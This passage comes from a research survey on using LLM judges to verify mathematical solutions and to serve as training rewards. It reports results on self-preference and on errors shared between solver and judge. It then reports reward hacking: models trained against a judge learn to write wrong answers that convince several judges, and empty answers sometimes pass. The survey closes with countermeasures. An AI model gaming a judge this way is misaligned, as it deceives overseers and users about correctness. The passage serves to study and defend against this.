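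Much of the apparent self-preference is therefore a failure to recognise certain wrong solutions, whoever wrote them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied when the solver and the judge share such failures. They had 37 models solve problems from nine datasets, including GSM8K and AIME, and judge their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. They measured a judge's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, the percentage of accepted solutions that are correct minus the percentage of all solutions that are correct. If 20% of all solutions are correct and 69% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 49 percentage points.

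For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled models, the gain was negligible when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged those of another model in its family, and largest when it judged those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems also accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family. When the judge and the solver were different models, the judge accepted more wrong solutions the more closely the solver's solutions resembled its own.

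LLM judges probably miss mistakes by related models because the models learn from similar data, so a judge tends to accept the same wrong steps that the solver is likely to write. The solver may also have caught the easier mistakes already. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has often already checked its solutions and missed the mistakes that remain, so a second check by the same model adds little.

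Some of the difference may come from the solutions themselves. When a strong model judges its own solutions, all the mistakes are a strong model's and may be subtle enough to mislead any judge. The solutions from other families include those of much weaker models.

### Training against a biased judge

A bias does more damage when the judge's verdict is also the training reward. As before, let q be the share of solutions that are correct, and t and f the chances that the judge accepts a correct one and a wrong one. The average reward is then

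qt + (1 − q)f

As with an outcome reward, training can raise this average by producing more correct solutions (a higher q) or by producing wrong ones that the judge is more likely to accept (a higher f). For example, if the judge over-rewards polish, training makes polished attempts more common, whether or not they are correct.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without a key, and trained it to make the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. A separate program checked the answers against the key, but training never used its results. Zhou repeated the run with three random seeds. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% during training, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

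Zhou then had other judges grade the same answers. The table shows, for one seed, the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44 | 55 |

The model had learned to write wrong answers that also convinced judges it had never trained against. Requiring all three judge families to agree helped less than it should have because their errors were correlated. Before training, all three accepted 44% of the wrong answers, compared with about 24% if their errors had been independent. Using their agreement as the training reward didn't solve the problem either.

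The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so length bias can't explain this result. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed the same, which shows that the judge's reward caused the inflation.

The gap depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. A judge can accept at most 100% of the answers, so the gap can't exceed the share that are wrong, 1 − q. Zhou had the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. In a test with written reasoning, where accuracy started at 84%, the gap after training was only 8.6 points. A model has much more room to exploit the judge on very hard problems than on problems it can mostly solve already.

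In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Supplying real answers for 1% of the problems prevented the drop. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how a doubt shared by several judges becomes a refusal to answer in the trained model. Even an empty answer can pass, as a few did in the grader checks in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), and people can deliberately get judges to accept one.

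### Countermeasures and their effects

A developer can have the LLM judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did. This removes order bias from the final choice but requires twice as many judgements. In the experiment with summaries, it would have left 24% to 53% of the pairs undecided. It also doesn't remove the other biases, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that balancing the order didn't necessarily bring scores closer to human ratings.

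**Self-preference and shared errors.** Lu and colleagues' results support using a judge from another model family, but the choice of family matters. In Zhou's table, before training, Llama accepted fewer of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen did, and Gemma accepted more. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging different judges' scores rarely beat the best single judge at selecting proofs. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests, judges showed less self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues added a control, the effect of reasoning was inconsistent, and Qwen models sometimes favoured themselves more after reasoning.

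In Zhou's experiment, an LLM judge accepted 71.9% of plausible wrong answers. The most effective change was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, which cut the share to 1.2%. Telling it to recompute the answer had no such effect. The improved judge continued to reject wrong answers when Zhou used it as the training reward. The method needs a problem with a short answer and a judge that can usually solve it, so it wouldn't work for proofs.

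LLM judges tend to grade too generously, and reference material can help them notice what is missing. On 19 hard problems, Mahdavi and colleagues' rubrics raised the share of Qwen3-30B's accepted solutions that had the right answer from 60% to 92%, although the rubrics may have revealed the answers. *RefGrader* (2025) found that ordinary single-reading graders gave too many points to weak and partial proofs, and that a multi-step procedure with several reference solutions graded substantially better. A reference alone isn't enough, since the judges in Ospanov and colleagues' voting test had one and still graded too generously. Their MABGrader method, which compares arguments for each possible grade, reduced Gemini 3 Pro's over-grading from 1.38 points to 0.34, but it turned Qwen3.5-27B from 1.81 points too generous to 0.98 too strict.

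Ospanov and colleagues also trained judges on proofs into which Claude Opus 4.6 had inserted errors worth a known number of points. With a reference solution, training reduced a 9B judge's average overscoring from 3.23 points to 0.27, and a 27B judge's from 1.54 to 0.77. The trained judges still disagreed with the assigned grades on many proofs, with quadratic weighted kappas of 0.35 and 0.47. Without a reference, the trained judges also had little average bias, because scores that were too high and too low largely cancelled out, but their kappas were below 0.1, hardly better than chance.

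**Unknown biases.** Regular human audits can reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for, but these experiments don't measure how much audits improve a judge. The audited sample needs to be fairly large. If 2% of the accepted solutions share a flaw, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the auditor still has to recognise the flaw. The audits have to continue throughout training because the model can learn new ways to get flawed solutions past the judge.

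Formal checks on a sample are useful because a proof checker such as Lean isn't influenced by order, length or style. In the JURY-RL experiments, answers accepted after a formal check were wrong less often than answers accepted by an LLM judge, though faulty translations into Lean still let some wrong answers through. A less demanding option is to rewrite the proof in a semi-formal structure and have a language model check that. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), this method located errors in mathematical papers better than an ordinary LLM verifier did on a set of 35 problems.

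Length and style biases remain largely unaddressed in mathematics. MiniMax rewrites proofs in a standard format to counter them, but it tested this only as part of a larger system. Answer anchoring also remains, and it could get worse if the judge commits to its own answer before grading. A judge that has found the correct answer may be more likely to accept a solution that reaches the same answer through flawed reasoning. It then works much like an answer filter that uses the judge's own answer as the key, and it lets through the same false positives.
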